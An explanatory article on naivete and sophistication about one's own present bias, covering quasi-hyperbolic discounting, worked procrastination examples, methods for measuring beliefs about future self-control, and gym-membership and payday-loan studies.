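# How well people foresee their own present bias: naivete and sophistication

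## What does it mean to be naive about one's own present bias?

Present bias is the extra weight people give to immediate costs and benefits, beyond any ordinary discounting of the future. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They say that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on February 1. If the choice is still open on April 1, most people are apt to put the work off, even though it means working an extra hour, because the seven hours would now start today.

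In February, the person may have known that she would put the work off, or she may have believed that she would do it on April 1. Economists call a person who foresees her own present bias sophisticated, and one who does not foresee it naive. Two people can have the same present bias and differ only in whether they foresee it. That difference alone can make them act differently, sometimes weeks before either is tempted.

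### The model

Most economists who study present bias use a formula called quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Write uₜ for how well off a person is in period t. At time t she tries to make this total as large as possible:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The factor δ (delta) represents ordinary discounting, which reduces the weight given to future well-being by the same proportion for each period of delay. The factor β (beta) represents present bias and multiplies all future well-being once, however far off it is. If β equals 1, there is no present bias, only ordinary discounting.

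The April example shows how a β below 1 reverses a choice. Take β = 0.8 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. In February both jobs lie in the future, so the person weighs them at 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 and prefers the seven hours. On April 1 the seven hours count in full, as 7, while the eight hours still count as 6.4, so the person now prefers the eight. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, give the general condition for a choice between exercise and a nap. If exercise takes effort c now and brings a health benefit b later, a person will nap today and want to exercise tomorrow whenever βb < c < b. Ericson and Laibson add that the direction of the bias depends on when the pleasure comes, so the rare person who loves the physical sensation of exercise will tend to do too much of it.

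The model represents what a person expects of herself with another parameter, β̂ (beta-hat), which is the β she believes her future selves will have. A sophisticated person, or sophisticate, has β̂ = β. A naive person, or naif, has β̂ = 1 while her true β is below 1, so she is present-biased today but thinks she won't be tomorrow. A partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1, so she expects to be present-biased but underestimates how much.

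The awareness share, (1 − β̂)/(1 − β), measures how much of her present bias a person foresees. It is 0 for the naif and 1 for the sophisticate. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, paid people online to transcribe strings of characters and estimated β for effort at 0.70 to 0.79 and β̂ at 0.80 to 0.88, depending on the statistical specification. The low ends of those ranges together give an awareness share of 0.20/0.30, or 67 percent, and the high ends give 0.12/0.21, or 57 percent. Other economists, including Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, instead report the ratio β/β̂, which is also 1 for the sophisticate. The two measures can differ a lot. A person with β = 0.95 who thinks she has no present bias has an awareness share of 0 but a ratio of 0.95, because she has so little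 bias to be unaware of.

Robert Strotz raised the question about beliefs in 1955, before the formula existed, in an article on inconsistent planning. He and Robert Pollak (1968) set out the two extreme assumptions and named them naive and sophisticated. Edmund Phelps and Pollak introduced the formula, also in 1968, to study generations. In their version, uₜ stood for the welfare of generation t, and β for how far the living favor themselves over all their descendants. In the 1990s David Laibson applied the formula to the successive selves of one person. Economists of that decade usually picked one of the two assumptions about beliefs. George Akerlof assumed naivete in 1991 and Laibson assumed sophistication, and O'Donoghue and Rabin complained that neither argued for the choice. Sophistication came more naturally to economists because it amounts to rational expectations about oneself.

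O'Donoghue and Rabin put the two assumptions side by side in their 1999 paper. They added the intermediate cases, along with β̂, in *Choice and Procrastination*, which they circulated in 2000 and published in 2001. There they defined a partially naive person as one who is quite certain of her β̂ and wrong about it. She does not suspect that she is too optimistic or expect to change her mind later. O'Donoghue and Rabin conceded that real people sometimes realize they are too often over-optimistic, but thought their version was the most realistic one they could work with.

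### One report and four Saturdays

O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrated the consequences with an example. A person usually sees a film on Saturdays. The local cinema is showing a mediocre film this week (worth 3 to her), a good one next week (5), a great one the week after (8), and a Johnny Depp film in week 4 (13). She has to write a report for work on one of these four Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so only the costs matter. Let β = 1/2, with no other discounting. Each Saturday she decides only whether to write the report that day, and she cannot commit herself to a later date.

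A person without present bias writes it in week 1, at a cost of 3.

The naif compares a cost of 3 today with a cost of 5 next week, which she weighs at 2.5. She is sure that she will write the report next week, so she goes to the mediocre film. In week 2 she compares 5 today with 8 next week, weighed at 4, and goes to the good film. In week 3 she compares 8 today with 13 next week, weighed at 6.5, and puts the report off again. In week 4 she has to write it and misses the film she most wanted to see, at a cost of 13.

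The sophisticate works backwards. She knows that in week 3 she would wait, because she would compare a cost of 8 with the week 4 cost of 13, which she would weigh at only 6.5. In week 2 she would therefore expect waiting to mean writing in week 4, and she would write immediately because 5 is less than 6.5. So in week 1 she compares a cost of 3 now with a cost of 5 in week 2, which she weighs at 2.5, and she waits one week. Her cost is 5, which is worse than 3 but much better than 13.

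Partial naivete does not simply fall in between. Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, reworked the same numbers for every belief from β̂ = 1/2 to β̂ = 1:

| β̂ | Awareness share | Writes the report in | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/8 to 1 | 0 to 75% | week 4 | 13 |
| 8/13 to just below 5/8 | just above 75%, to 77% | week 1 | 3 |
| 1/2 to just below 8/13 | just above 77%, to 100% | week 2 | 5 |

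A person who foresees three quarters of her bias does no better than one who foresees none of it. In a narrow band where she foresees slightly more than three quarters, she does better than the sophisticate, even though she is still mistaken. With β̂ = 0.62, for example, she expects that she would write the report in week 3 (8 is slightly less than 0.62 × 13) and would therefore wait in week 2 (5 is slightly more than 0.62 × 8). She thinks that waiting now would lead to a cost of 8, which she weighs at 4. That is more than the cost of writing the report now, so her wrong forecast leads her to write it at once, which is the best outcome.

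The same numbers can also represent rewards. The person has a coupon for one film and no money for another, so she can take only one reward: 3 in week 1, 5 in week 2, 8 in week 3 or 13 in week 4. Without present bias, she waits for the 13. The naif waits through weeks 1 and 2, because half of 13 is more than 3 or 5. In week 3 she compares 8 now with 13 later, weighed at 6.5, and takes the 8. The sophisticate again works backwards, and she does worse because she correctly predicts her own weakness. She knows she would take the 8 in week 3. In week 2, waiting would therefore bring 8, weighed at 4, so she would take the 5. In week 1, waiting would bring only that 5, weighed at 2.5, so she takes the 3 and sees the mediocre film.

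In both versions the sophisticate acts earlier than the naif because she is rightly pessimistic about what she will do if she waits. Acting earlier helps when the cost is immediate and the benefit comes later, but it hurts when the pleasure is immediate and waiting would have been better.

O'Donoghue and Rabin judged outcomes by the long-run criterion, which defines a person's welfare by what she prefers when no option is immediate. They proved that sophisticates always do at least as well as naifs by this criterion when a single task has immediate costs. They could not prove a general ranking for immediate rewards. A small, early indulgence can keep a sophisticate from a later, worse one that a naif would give in to.

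The ranking also depends on there being only one task. In another of their examples, the films are worth 6, 11 and 21 over three weeks, again with β = 1/2. With one coupon, the sophisticate sees the film worth 6 and the naif sees the one worth 11. With two coupons, to be used in different weeks, the naif uses them in the first two weeks and gets 17, while the sophisticate waits and gets 32. She foresees that if she uses a coupon now, she will use the other next week. If she waits, she can use only one next week, which commits her to keeping one for the film worth 21.

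Sophistication can hide present bias from an observer. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagined a student who has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and would ideally write it on Saturday. With β = 1/2, a naive student writes it on Sunday. A sophisticated student writes it on Friday, earlier than someone with no bias, because she knows that if she waited until Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. An observer who judged her present bias by when she finished would conclude that she had none.

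Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, showed that the contrast between costs and rewards extends beyond these small examples. They represented a task with many steps as a network of paths, with a cost for each step, and asked how badly each type could do. A sophisticate's total cost is never more than 1/β times the minimum, however large the network. A naif's cost can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and so can the cost of anyone who even partly underestimates her bias. A person who overestimates her bias, with β̂ below β, is nearly as safe as the sophisticate, with a cost of at most 1/β̂ times the minimum. When the steps carry rewards instead, the naif always collects at least a fraction β of the best total, while a sophisticate may get only an exponentially small part of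 it.

These are worst cases, and they don't tell us how often ordinary life resembles them.

### How a small error can produce a long delay

Suppose a person with a β of 0.80 has a chore that takes 50 units of effort whenever she does it, and each week of delay loses her 5 units of later benefit. Doing the chore today weighs 50. Doing it in one week weighs 0.80 × 55 = 44, in two weeks 48, and in three weeks 52, so she will tolerate a delay of two weeks but not three.

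If she is sophisticated, she knows that her later selves have the same tolerance, and she does the chore within the first three weeks. If instead β̂ is 0.84, an awareness share of 80 percent, she thinks her later selves will tolerate a delay of one week (which they would weigh at 46.2) but not two (50.4). She therefore expects that if she waits now, the chore will be done in two weeks at the latest. She is willing to accept that delay, so she waits. She reasons the same way every week, and the chore never gets done. With β̂ at 0.83, only 0.01 lower, she would correctly predict a tolerance of two weeks and do the chore within three.

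In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that a person puts a task off forever whenever she underestimates, by at least one period, how long a delay she will tolerate in the future. If her belief about her future self-control, β̂, is even slightly above the true value, β, there is some task for which this happens. Each postponement does little harm, but the naif keeps making the same small mistake, while the sophisticate makes it only once because she knows when she would do the task if she waited.

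Sarver constructs such a task by letting its cost grow each week by a factor larger than 1/β̂ but smaller than 1/β. The growth is too slow to make her act today but fast enough that she believes she will act next week. With β = 0.80 and β̂ = 0.82, weekly growth of 23 percent meets both conditions, and after ten weeks of postponement the cost is about eight times its starting level.

Sarver also proved that in any given task, a person whose β̂ is close enough to her β behaves exactly as a sophisticate would. In the four-week report, any β̂ below 8/13 is close enough. The degree of naivete that does no harm therefore depends on the task, and no degree above zero is harmless in every task.

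Having more tasks to choose from can make the delay worse. A naif plans to do the task with the best long-run payoff, but whether she does it today depends on how the immediate effort compares with what she would lose by a brief delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin described an employee who would invest her savings in the company's retirement plan at once if it offered a single fund. If it offers several, she may invest in none, because she keeps planning to work out the best one soon.

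All of this assumes that the person can calculate every future cost exactly, and the sharp jumps depend on that assumption. Suppose instead that the cost of the chore with β = 0.80 varies randomly from week to week, with every value between 0 and 100 equally likely, so the average is still 50. The person now does the chore in the first week its cost falls below some cutoff. The sophisticate's cutoff is 25.8, and she finishes after 3.9 weeks on average, counting the first week. The complete naif's cutoff is 25.3, and he finishes after just under 4 weeks. The person with β̂ = 0.84, who would never have done the chore at a fixed cost, is between the two.

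The effect becomes gradual for two reasons. First, a small error in β̂ now slightly shifts the predicted probability of doing the task next week, and therefore the cutoff, instead of flipping the prediction from "I will certainly do it next week" to "I certainly won't". Second, even a badly biased person eventually reaches a week when the task is easy enough that they do it.

Allcott and colleagues proved a result of this kind for borrowers who decide each period whether to repay a loan or renew it, when the cost of repaying varies randomly. Behavior in their model changes continuously with naivete. If the variation is large enough, present bias and naivete make no difference, since everyone repays in good times and renews in bad ones. As the variation shrinks towards zero, anyone who stays even slightly naive goes back to postponing repayment endlessly. They also showed that lasting naivete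 can be very costly only when people are observed to put off repayment almost every time, so records of how often people repay provide a practical check on claims of ruinous procrastination.

### What naivete is not

Impatience is a low δ, a steady dislike of waiting. An impatient person with β = 1 might choose the eight hours on April 15 when asked in February, and choose them again on April 1. She may save little and exercise rarely, but that was her plan. Because she does what she planned, she has nothing to be naive about. Ericson and Laibson express the difference in discount rates. A present-biased person discounts the step from now to the next period at 1 − βδ, and every later step at the lower rate 1 − δ. Naivete is also distinct from the bias itself. A naif and a sophisticate with the same β will make the same choice when offered a single choice between something now and something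 at a fixed later date. They choose differently only when today's decision depends on what they think they will do next.

Projection bias is the tendency to assume that one's present state will last. A hungry shopper buys too much food because he imagines being hungry all week, and someone who has just eaten buys too little. These shoppers misjudge how they will feel. A naif may know exactly how tired she will be on Thursday evening but underestimate how much that tiredness will affect her choice when the time comes. Projection bias can also make a forecast too hopeful or too gloomy, depending on the person's state when making it, whereas naivete about present bias always makes people overestimate how patient they will be.

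Circumstances can change too. Someone who planned to run but then twisted an ankle has not given in to temptation. Ericson and Laibson therefore include circumstances in their definition of consistent preferences. The runner is consistent if she would have said in advance, "if my ankle is twisted, I will not run". In practice, an observer rarely sees all the circumstances. Cerrone and colleagues cite Philipp Strack and Dmitry Taubinsky (2026), who showed that when a study records only which option people chose in advance and which they chose later, new information can explain the same reversals as present bias. Measuring how much money people would accept to take one option over the other can help distinguish the two explanations.

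A single broken plan is therefore weak evidence about a person's β̂. Repeated forecast errors in the same direction are better evidence, but they don't show why the person was too optimistic. When Allcott and colleagues assumed instead that borrowers foresaw their own present bias correctly but misjudged how costly repayment would be, the number they had interpreted as β/β̂ measured that misjudgment. Someone with no present bias can also break a plan because of the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long one's own task will take despite knowing that similar tasks ran late.

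## How can a study measure what people believe about their future self-control?

Researchers can't estimate β̂ from a record of broken plans alone. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with members of an American gym and built it around three quantities: how people want to behave later, how they expect to behave, and how they actually behave.

Suppose a gym visit brings a later benefit worth $10, and the effort of going on any given evening is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $20. A week ahead, a member wants to go whenever the effort will cost less than $10, which is half of all evenings. If her β is 0.6, she will go only when it costs less than $6, which is 30 percent of evenings. If her β̂ is 0.8, she expects to go on 40 percent. Her attendance falls 20 percentage points short of what she wants. She foresees 10 of those points because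 she perceives some of her bias, and she fails to predict the other 10. The half she foresees matches her awareness share of 0.2/0.4.

A naif would expect to go on 50 percent of evenings, which matches their wish, and a sophisticate on 30 percent, which matches their behavior. Comparing only wishes with expectations therefore doesn't distinguish a naif from someone with no present bias, because both expect to do what they wish. Comparing only expectations with behavior doesn't distinguish a sophisticate from someone with no present bias, because both predict correctly.

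Behavior is the easiest of the three to measure. Carrera and colleagues counted swipes of membership cards, and Allcott and colleagues looked up payday borrowers in a database of all such loans in Indiana. For expectations, both teams simply asked. Allcott and colleagues had borrowers state the chance that they would take out another payday loan in the next eight weeks, in steps of 10 percentage points. (In a pilot with an open answer box, people were more likely to write 0, 50 or 100.)

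If a borrower says there is a 70 percent chance that she will borrow, neither borrowing nor not borrowing proves her wrong. Researchers therefore compare average forecasts with average behavior across many people. Even the average can mislead if something unexpected happens to everyone at once. A jump in unemployment would make borrowers look naive, so Allcott and colleagues checked Indiana's unemployment rate, which moved by only 0.1 percentage points during their study.

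What people want is harder to measure than what they expect. Deborah Cobb-Clark and colleagues (2024) asked people for both their ideal body weight and the weight they expected to have in a year. Cerrone and colleagues object that someone who expects to miss her ideal may not care enough about it to make the effort. She would then count as sophisticated even though she has no self-control problem to foresee.

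Experiments with paid work can get around this by letting people choose in advance. On the first day of their study, Cerrone and colleagues asked participants how many jobs they wanted to do the next day at each of five wages, and how many they thought they would choose when the time came. On the second day the participants chose again. A random draw then determined which of the choices they had to carry out, which gave them a reason to take each one seriously.

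### What people will pay to change their own behavior

Because a gym can't easily hold its members to a choice they made last week, Carrera and colleagues inferred what people wanted from how much they would pay for an incentive. Allcott and colleagues adapted the method to payday loans, offering borrowers $100, payable about 12 weeks later, if they took out no payday loan in the next eight weeks.

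A borrower might think the offer would cut her chance of borrowing from 70 percent to 50 percent. If she has no present bias and is risk-neutral, meaning that she values a gamble at its average payout, the offer is equivalent to a gift of $100 combined with a $100 increase in the price of borrowing. Half the time she will borrow anyway and lose the full $100, which costs her $50 on average. Another 20 percent of the time, she will give up a loan because of the offer. That loan was worth something to her, but less than $100, or she would have taken it. If those values are evenly spread between zero and $100, she loses $50 each time, or $10 on average. The higher price therefore costs her $60 in all, so she should value the offer at $40.

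Now suppose she would turn down any sure payment below $50 to keep the offer. The extra $10 is the behavior change premium, the amount a person pays for an incentive beyond its worth to someone who expects to act as they now wish. She pays it because she expects to borrow more often than she now wants to, and the offer would lower her chance of borrowing by 20 percentage points. The premium therefore comes to $50 for each loan avoided. A complete naif with the same expectations would value the offer at only $40, however strong her actual bias, so the premium measures the bias people think they have.

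The same reasoning works for a reward per gym visit. Write w(p) for the sure payment that a member considers as good as p dollars per visit, and a(p) for the number of visits she expects to make at that reward. If the reward rises by Δ dollars, the premium per dollar of increase is approximately

[w(p + Δ) − w(p)]/Δ − [a(p) + a(p + Δ)]/2

A member who expects 8 visits without a reward and 9 with a reward of $1 per visit should value the reward at about $8.50. If she values it at $10, her premium is about $1.50. The $8.50 figure is a good approximation as long as expected visits rise roughly in a straight line as the reward increases.

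To calculate β̂ from the premium, the researcher also needs to know the later benefit of the behavior. In the model of Carrera and colleagues, the premium for each additional visit is (1 − β̂) × (b + p + Δ/2), where b is the later benefit of a visit. The member with the $1.50 premium has a β̂ of 0.8 if that benefit is worth $7 to her, but 0.9 if it is worth $14.50. A positive premium alone shows that people perceive some present bias, but not how much.

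The $100 offer is a gamble, so a borrower who dislikes risk will value it less, and her premium will understate how much she wants to change. Allcott and colleagues measured risk aversion separately by asking how much guaranteed money people would accept instead of a coin flip for $100.

The error can also go in the other direction if people like any incentive a researcher offers, or feel they ought to. Allcott and colleagues described their offer to borrowers as "extra motivation to stay debt-free" and the sure payment as avoiding that pressure. They acknowledged that this wording might sway people, but thought it was balanced and that borrowers needed to see what was at stake. Carrera and colleagues left the step from no reward to $1 per visit out of their preferred estimate, because a general liking for incentives would inflate that step most. Random mistakes are less of a problem because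 some people overvalue an incentive and others undervalue it, so the errors cancel in the average. They would not cancel in a yes-or-no offer of a commitment contract.

### Why researchers can't simply reward accurate forecasts

Economists usually prefer to pay people for correct answers, since people may answer carelessly otherwise. But people who are paid to forecast their own behavior can change that behavior to match the forecast.

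Suppose a gym member expects to go 8 times in the next month but wishes she would go 12 times. A researcher offers her $50 if her forecast turns out to be right. She can forecast 12 to give her later self an extra $50 reason to go as often as she now wants. If the prize is enough to get her there, the researcher records an accurate forecast and never learns that she would otherwise have gone 8 times. If it isn't enough, the researcher records an overoptimistic forecast, even though she expected to go only 8 times without the prize. Only people who perceive their own present bias have this reason to misreport, and they are the people the study is trying to identify. The prize can also change the behavior of people who forecast honestly, because it gives them a reason to match their forecast.

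Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, offered prizes for accurate predictions anyway. They showed that the distortion should be small when the prize is small, people can adjust their effort finely, and they know in advance how unpleasant the work will be. They also varied the prize at random between $0.25 and $8.25 and found no effect on the predictions or the later choices. Carrera and colleagues and Allcott and colleagues reply that the theoretical result doesn't apply to settings like theirs, where people don't know how busy or short of money they will be. Both teams paid nothing for accuracy, relying instead on people having no reason to lie and on forecast errors averaging out.

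Cerrone and colleagues compromised by offering a very small prize. They drew one of each participant's 15 predictions at random and paid 20 pence if it was within two jobs of the participant's actual choice, so each accurate prediction was worth 1.33 pence on average. That is too little to be much use as a commitment device, but it also gives participants little reason to think carefully about their present bias, which changed their choices by only about half a job on average. Someone who ignored the bias entirely could easily predict their choice to within two jobs, and 87 percent of all predictions were that accurate.

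Researchers also have to decide whether to remind people of their forecasts before the final choice. Augenblick and Rabin did, but Cerrone and colleagues followed Anastassia Fedyk (2024) in giving no reminder, because people who have just seen their forecast may stick to it to be consistent. That would make them look better at predicting their own behavior than they are.

### Why finishing times can't reveal present bias

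Forecasts and valuations are expensive to collect, while tax offices and city governments already have records of when people file returns and pay fines. But finishing at the last minute does not prove that someone is present-biased, because the effort a task takes varies from day to day, and a person with no present bias may be waiting for an easier day.

If people have to finish a task today or tomorrow and half of them finish today, an observer who sees only finishing times can't tell whether they are present-biased. When the effort required each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, people with no present bias expect 50 tomorrow, so they do the task today if it takes less than 50, and half of them finish today. People with β = 0.8 would weigh tomorrow's effort at 40, and only 40 percent would finish today. But if the effort is 20 on half of all days and 100 on the other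 half, the average is 60, people with β = 0.8 weigh it at 48, and half of them finish today.

Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, proved that the problem is general. They assumed that the observer has nearly ideal data, knowing the exact probability that a person finishes on each day if she hasn't already. They also assumed that each day's costs and benefits are drawn independently from the same distribution. Under these conditions, the probability of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, with or without present bias. Conversely, for any such pattern and any β, some distribution of costs and benefits produces exactly that pattern, whether the person is sophisticated or completely naive. The observer can therefore always explain the data without present bias (β = 1).

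In one example, people have ten days to pay a parking fine before a $5 penalty. One group has no present bias, and the other is sophisticated with β = 0.7. The two groups face different distributions of hassle, yet they have almost the same chance of paying on each day. In another example, a person with no present bias has five days to complete a task. An observer knows the average and spread of the payoffs but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. Depending on the assumed shape, the observer estimates β at anywhere from 0.56 to 0.82, when the true value is 1. With some of the wrong shapes, the model fits so well that the observer would see no sign of the error.

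New York City parking tickets have several deadlines, with a further penalty for missing each one. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023), in *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, found numerically that the multiple deadlines hardly help to identify present bias from when people pay. In their calculations, people with β = 0.8 paid at almost the same rate each day as people with no bias once the authors reduced the range of possible costs by about a quarter. Making the biased people sophisticated instead of naive changed the payment rates too little to see on a graph, so payment times were even less informative about β̂ than about β. Some people who pay late have also forgotten about the ticket.

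Heidhues and Strack show that valuations would help measure present bias. A researcher could ask people each day what they would pay to have someone else do their taxes immediately. The value of waiting should fall a lot as the days run out if people are waiting for an easier day, and more slowly if they are present-biased. But in the paper's five-day example, a researcher would learn almost nothing about β from the valuations. With 20 days, the researcher could estimate β closely, provided the researcher already knows δ.

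### When a changed choice reflects new information

Asking people to choose once in advance and again on the day seems more promising. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) did this with snacks. About 50 percent of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only about 20 percent did when they could choose again on the day. Many economists regard this as a classic demonstration of present bias.

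Strack and Taubinsky (2021, published 2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that the same numbers can arise without present bias. Suppose each person has an 80 percent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack on the day by 1 unit, and a 20 percent chance of feeling so overfed that she prefers the healthy one by 5 units. Someone who doesn't yet know how she will feel should choose the healthy snack, since 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38 percent of people don't know a week ahead and the rest do know, about 50 percent will choose the healthy snack in advance and 20 percent on the day, and everyone who switches will switch to the unhealthy one.

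Strack and Taubinsky proved that such explanations are very hard to rule out. They considered people who plan to do half of a job today and half later, and then get a chance to revise the split. If each person has a single favorite split and likes others less the further they are from it, the choices contradict time consistency only if people always revise in the same direction, not just on average. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no study that found this pattern. In another example, people planned an even split but did 45 percent of the work in the first period on average. The estimates of β for this case ranged from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on assumptions about how the cost of effort rises and what people learn between the two choices.

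Measuring preferences in money makes the test much stronger. Suppose that a week ahead a person would pay $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead 80 percent of the time, and $5 to get the healthy one 20 percent of the time. On average she values the healthy snack at only 20 cents more than the unhealthy one (0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1). If she had no present bias and knew these odds, she would have been willing to pay only 20 cents in advance. New information can raise or lower her valuation on a particular day, but it can't explain why her average valuation on the day differs from her valuation in advance. Her choices alone could not show this difference, because they don't reveal how strongly she prefers one snack to the other.

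For this to work, the money has to be worth the same to her at both times, whatever she learns in between. That is plausible for small sums that people receive well after both choices. Strack and Taubinsky think that Augenblick and Rabin's experiment meets this condition, because participants chose how much work to do for money they would get later. If a participant with β = 0.8 would do an extra task for $1 when choosing in advance, she would want $1.25 on average to do it immediately. Strack and Taubinsky also say that the gym and payday studies, which were run in the field, come close to meeting the necessary conditions.

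Even a money test assumes that people know the odds. Someone with no present bias could also offer $1 in advance if she overestimated her chance of feeling overfed.

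## Do people foresee how rarely they will go to the gym?

A naive person who joins a gym will go less often than she expects, so she may choose the wrong membership. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) looked for this mistake in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, using the records of 7,752 members at three New England health clubs over three years.

### Paying by the month

Two of the clubs sold the same three options. A monthly membership cost $70 to $85 and renewed automatically until the member cancelled in person or in writing. An annual membership cost ten times the monthly fee and ended after a year unless the member signed up again. Both memberships gave unlimited entry. The third option was a ten-visit pass for $100. The third club sold similar options at lower prices.

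With passes at $10 a visit, a monthly fee of $80 saves money only for someone who goes more than eight times a month. DellaVigna and Malmendier looked at 866 monthly members who paid at least $70 a month and had no large employer subsidy. In their first six months, these members went 4.36 times a month on average and paid $17.27 per visit. Eighty percent would have paid less for the same visits with passes. Among those who joined early enough for the researchers to follow them for several years, the average monthly member lost $614 of the $1,423 she paid the club over her whole membership.

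Faulty counting is unlikely to explain the low attendance. An employee collected each member's card at the front desk and swiped it while the member exercised, so there was no queue that might have led staff to let people in unrecorded. The clubs also had to report attendance to companies that subsidized their employees' memberships.

The researchers asked 48 gym users in a California shopping mall how often they expected to go in the next month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, while members in the club records averaged 4.17. Someone who went 9.5 times a month would be right to pay a flat fee. When told to imagine that they expected to go only five times a month, 30 of the 48 preferred the passes to a $70 monthly membership. But the survey can't show that any particular member made a wrong forecast, because the people interviewed were not the members in the club records and came from the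 other side of the country.

### Putting off the cancellation

Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of her membership, and she paid $187 for that time. For one in five, the gap was at least four months.

That is much too long for someone who correctly foresees when she will cancel. Suppose a member will never go again and is paying $70 a month, or $2.33 a day. The nuisance of cancelling varies from day to day, but on one day in five she would pay at most $10 to avoid it. If she would cancel on any such day, she waits at most four days on average. If she would let such a day pass, she must think that waiting for an easier one is worth the fees. Waiting can save her at most $10 of nuisance, so at $2.33 a day she must expect to wait no more than 4.3 days. If her expectations are right, her average wait is no longer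 than that.

Present bias alone hardly changes this. For a sophisticate with β = 0.8, the limit rises to just over five days. A naif can wait for months because she keeps expecting to cancel within a few days. DellaVigna and Malmendier simulated naive members with β = 0.7 who lost $1 a day by keeping their contracts. The simulated members delayed for about two months on average, and about a fifth delayed for more than four months, as in the records.

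The match holds only if the nuisance of cancelling is fairly steady. If it varies a lot, the simulated delays become too short, as they did for the chore whose burden varied from week to week.

The two kinds of membership offer another test, because only the monthly one takes effort to leave. After 14 months, about 40 percent of annual members were still enrolled. Monthly members were 6.6 percentage points, or 17 percent, more likely to be enrolled, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences. This is the opposite of what one would expect, since monthly members pay extra for the freedom to leave at any time and keener members tend to choose the annual contract (annual members went 10 percent more often in months two to four). After 26 months the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

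Attendance fits the same explanation. Full-price annual members averaged 4.36 visits a month in their first year. Those who signed up again averaged 5.98 in their second, because the people who rarely went had let their contracts end. Monthly members who rarely went were still paying, and among full-price monthly members who stayed, average attendance fell from 4.36 visits a month in the first six months to 3.63 in the next six.

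### Other reasons to overpay

A member without present bias wouldn't pay more under a flat fee just to make extra visits free, because she could make the same visits with passes for less. A sophisticate might pay more in advance, because she knows that she will be reluctant to go and that a $10 charge at each visit would give her another excuse to stay at home. This could explain why members pay $17 a visit, but not why they take two months to cancel, or why people in the mall expected more than twice as many visits as club members made.

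Some members may dislike bills that vary, but the sums are too small for that to matter much. Others may dislike paperwork, but buying a pass took only a few minutes and a simple form, and they would have to be willing to spend more than $70 to avoid it. Members may also forget to cancel. Those who knew they were forgetful should have preferred the annual contract, which ends automatically, yet nearly nine in ten members started with a monthly one. Even members who overestimated their memory would have had no reason to overpay in the months when they were still going.

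Sales pressure is harder to rule out. Most members go so rarely that the club earns more from a flat fee than from passes, so its employees have a reason to keep quiet about the passes or to push people towards a membership. DellaVigna and Malmendier could check whether people knew about the alternative because one health insurer offered its customers either 20 percent off a membership or single visits at $6, and listed both offers together. The 1,566 customers who claimed the discount on a monthly membership still paid $10.31 per visit on average. They had evidently seen the cheaper option, but an employee may have talked them out of it. Pressure at the desk doesn't explain the forecasts people made in the mall, and members who wanted to leave could avoid it by cancelling in writing. The researchers accepted that persuasion might still explain some of their findings.

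The gym data do not distinguish naivete from overestimated efficiency. A person with no present bias may still expect to be better organized next month than she will be. She would then overestimate both how often she will exercise and how soon she will cancel, just as a naif would. If she were wrong only about exercise, for example because she expected to enjoy it more than she did, she would overpay but would have no reason to put off cancelling. Members who paid more per visit did take longer to cancel, with a correlation of about 0.19. This suggests that the two mistakes have a common cause, but the cause could be either naivete or overestimated efficiency.

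### How a gym prices for optimistic customers

DellaVigna and Malmendier explained in *Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004) how a gym can design its contracts around its customers' mistakes. Their argument applies to any product with immediate drawbacks and delayed benefits.

The gym member from before has β = 0.6 and β̂ = 0.8. Each visit brings her a later benefit worth $10 and takes effort equivalent to losing anywhere from $0 to $20. Suppose each visit costs the gym $4, and the gym can charge a price at the door and a monthly fee as high as the value she expects from the membership. She signs up before the month begins, so the fee, the effort and the benefit all lie in the future.

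If its customers had no present bias, the gym would do best to charge $4 at the door, which just covers its cost, and make its profit from the monthly fee. For this customer, the best door price is lower than that by

(1 − β̂)b + (β̂ − β)b

where b is the later benefit. Both terms come to $2, so the best door price is zero. The term (1 − β̂)b reflects the bias she foresees. She knows that she will need encouragement to go, and she will pay a higher monthly fee to get it. The term (β̂ − β)b reflects the bias she doesn't foresee. She overestimates how often she will walk in for free, so the gym earns more by moving its charges from the door to the monthly fee.

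The table shows what happens over a month of 30 evenings, with free entry, for different values of β̂:

| β̂ | Visits she expects | Visits she makes | Highest monthly fee she accepts | What membership is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (sophisticated) | 12 − 3 = 9 | 9 | $63 | $63 |
| 0.8 (partially naive) | 12 | 9 | $72 | $63 |
| 1 (naive) | 15 | 9 | $75 | $63 |

The sophisticate correctly expects nine visits, three fewer than the partially naive customer expects. All three customers go nine times, which is the right number by the long-run criterion, because free entry gets them to go whenever the later benefit exceeds their effort plus the gym's cost. The naif loses money, though, because she pays up to $12 a month more than the membership is worth to her.

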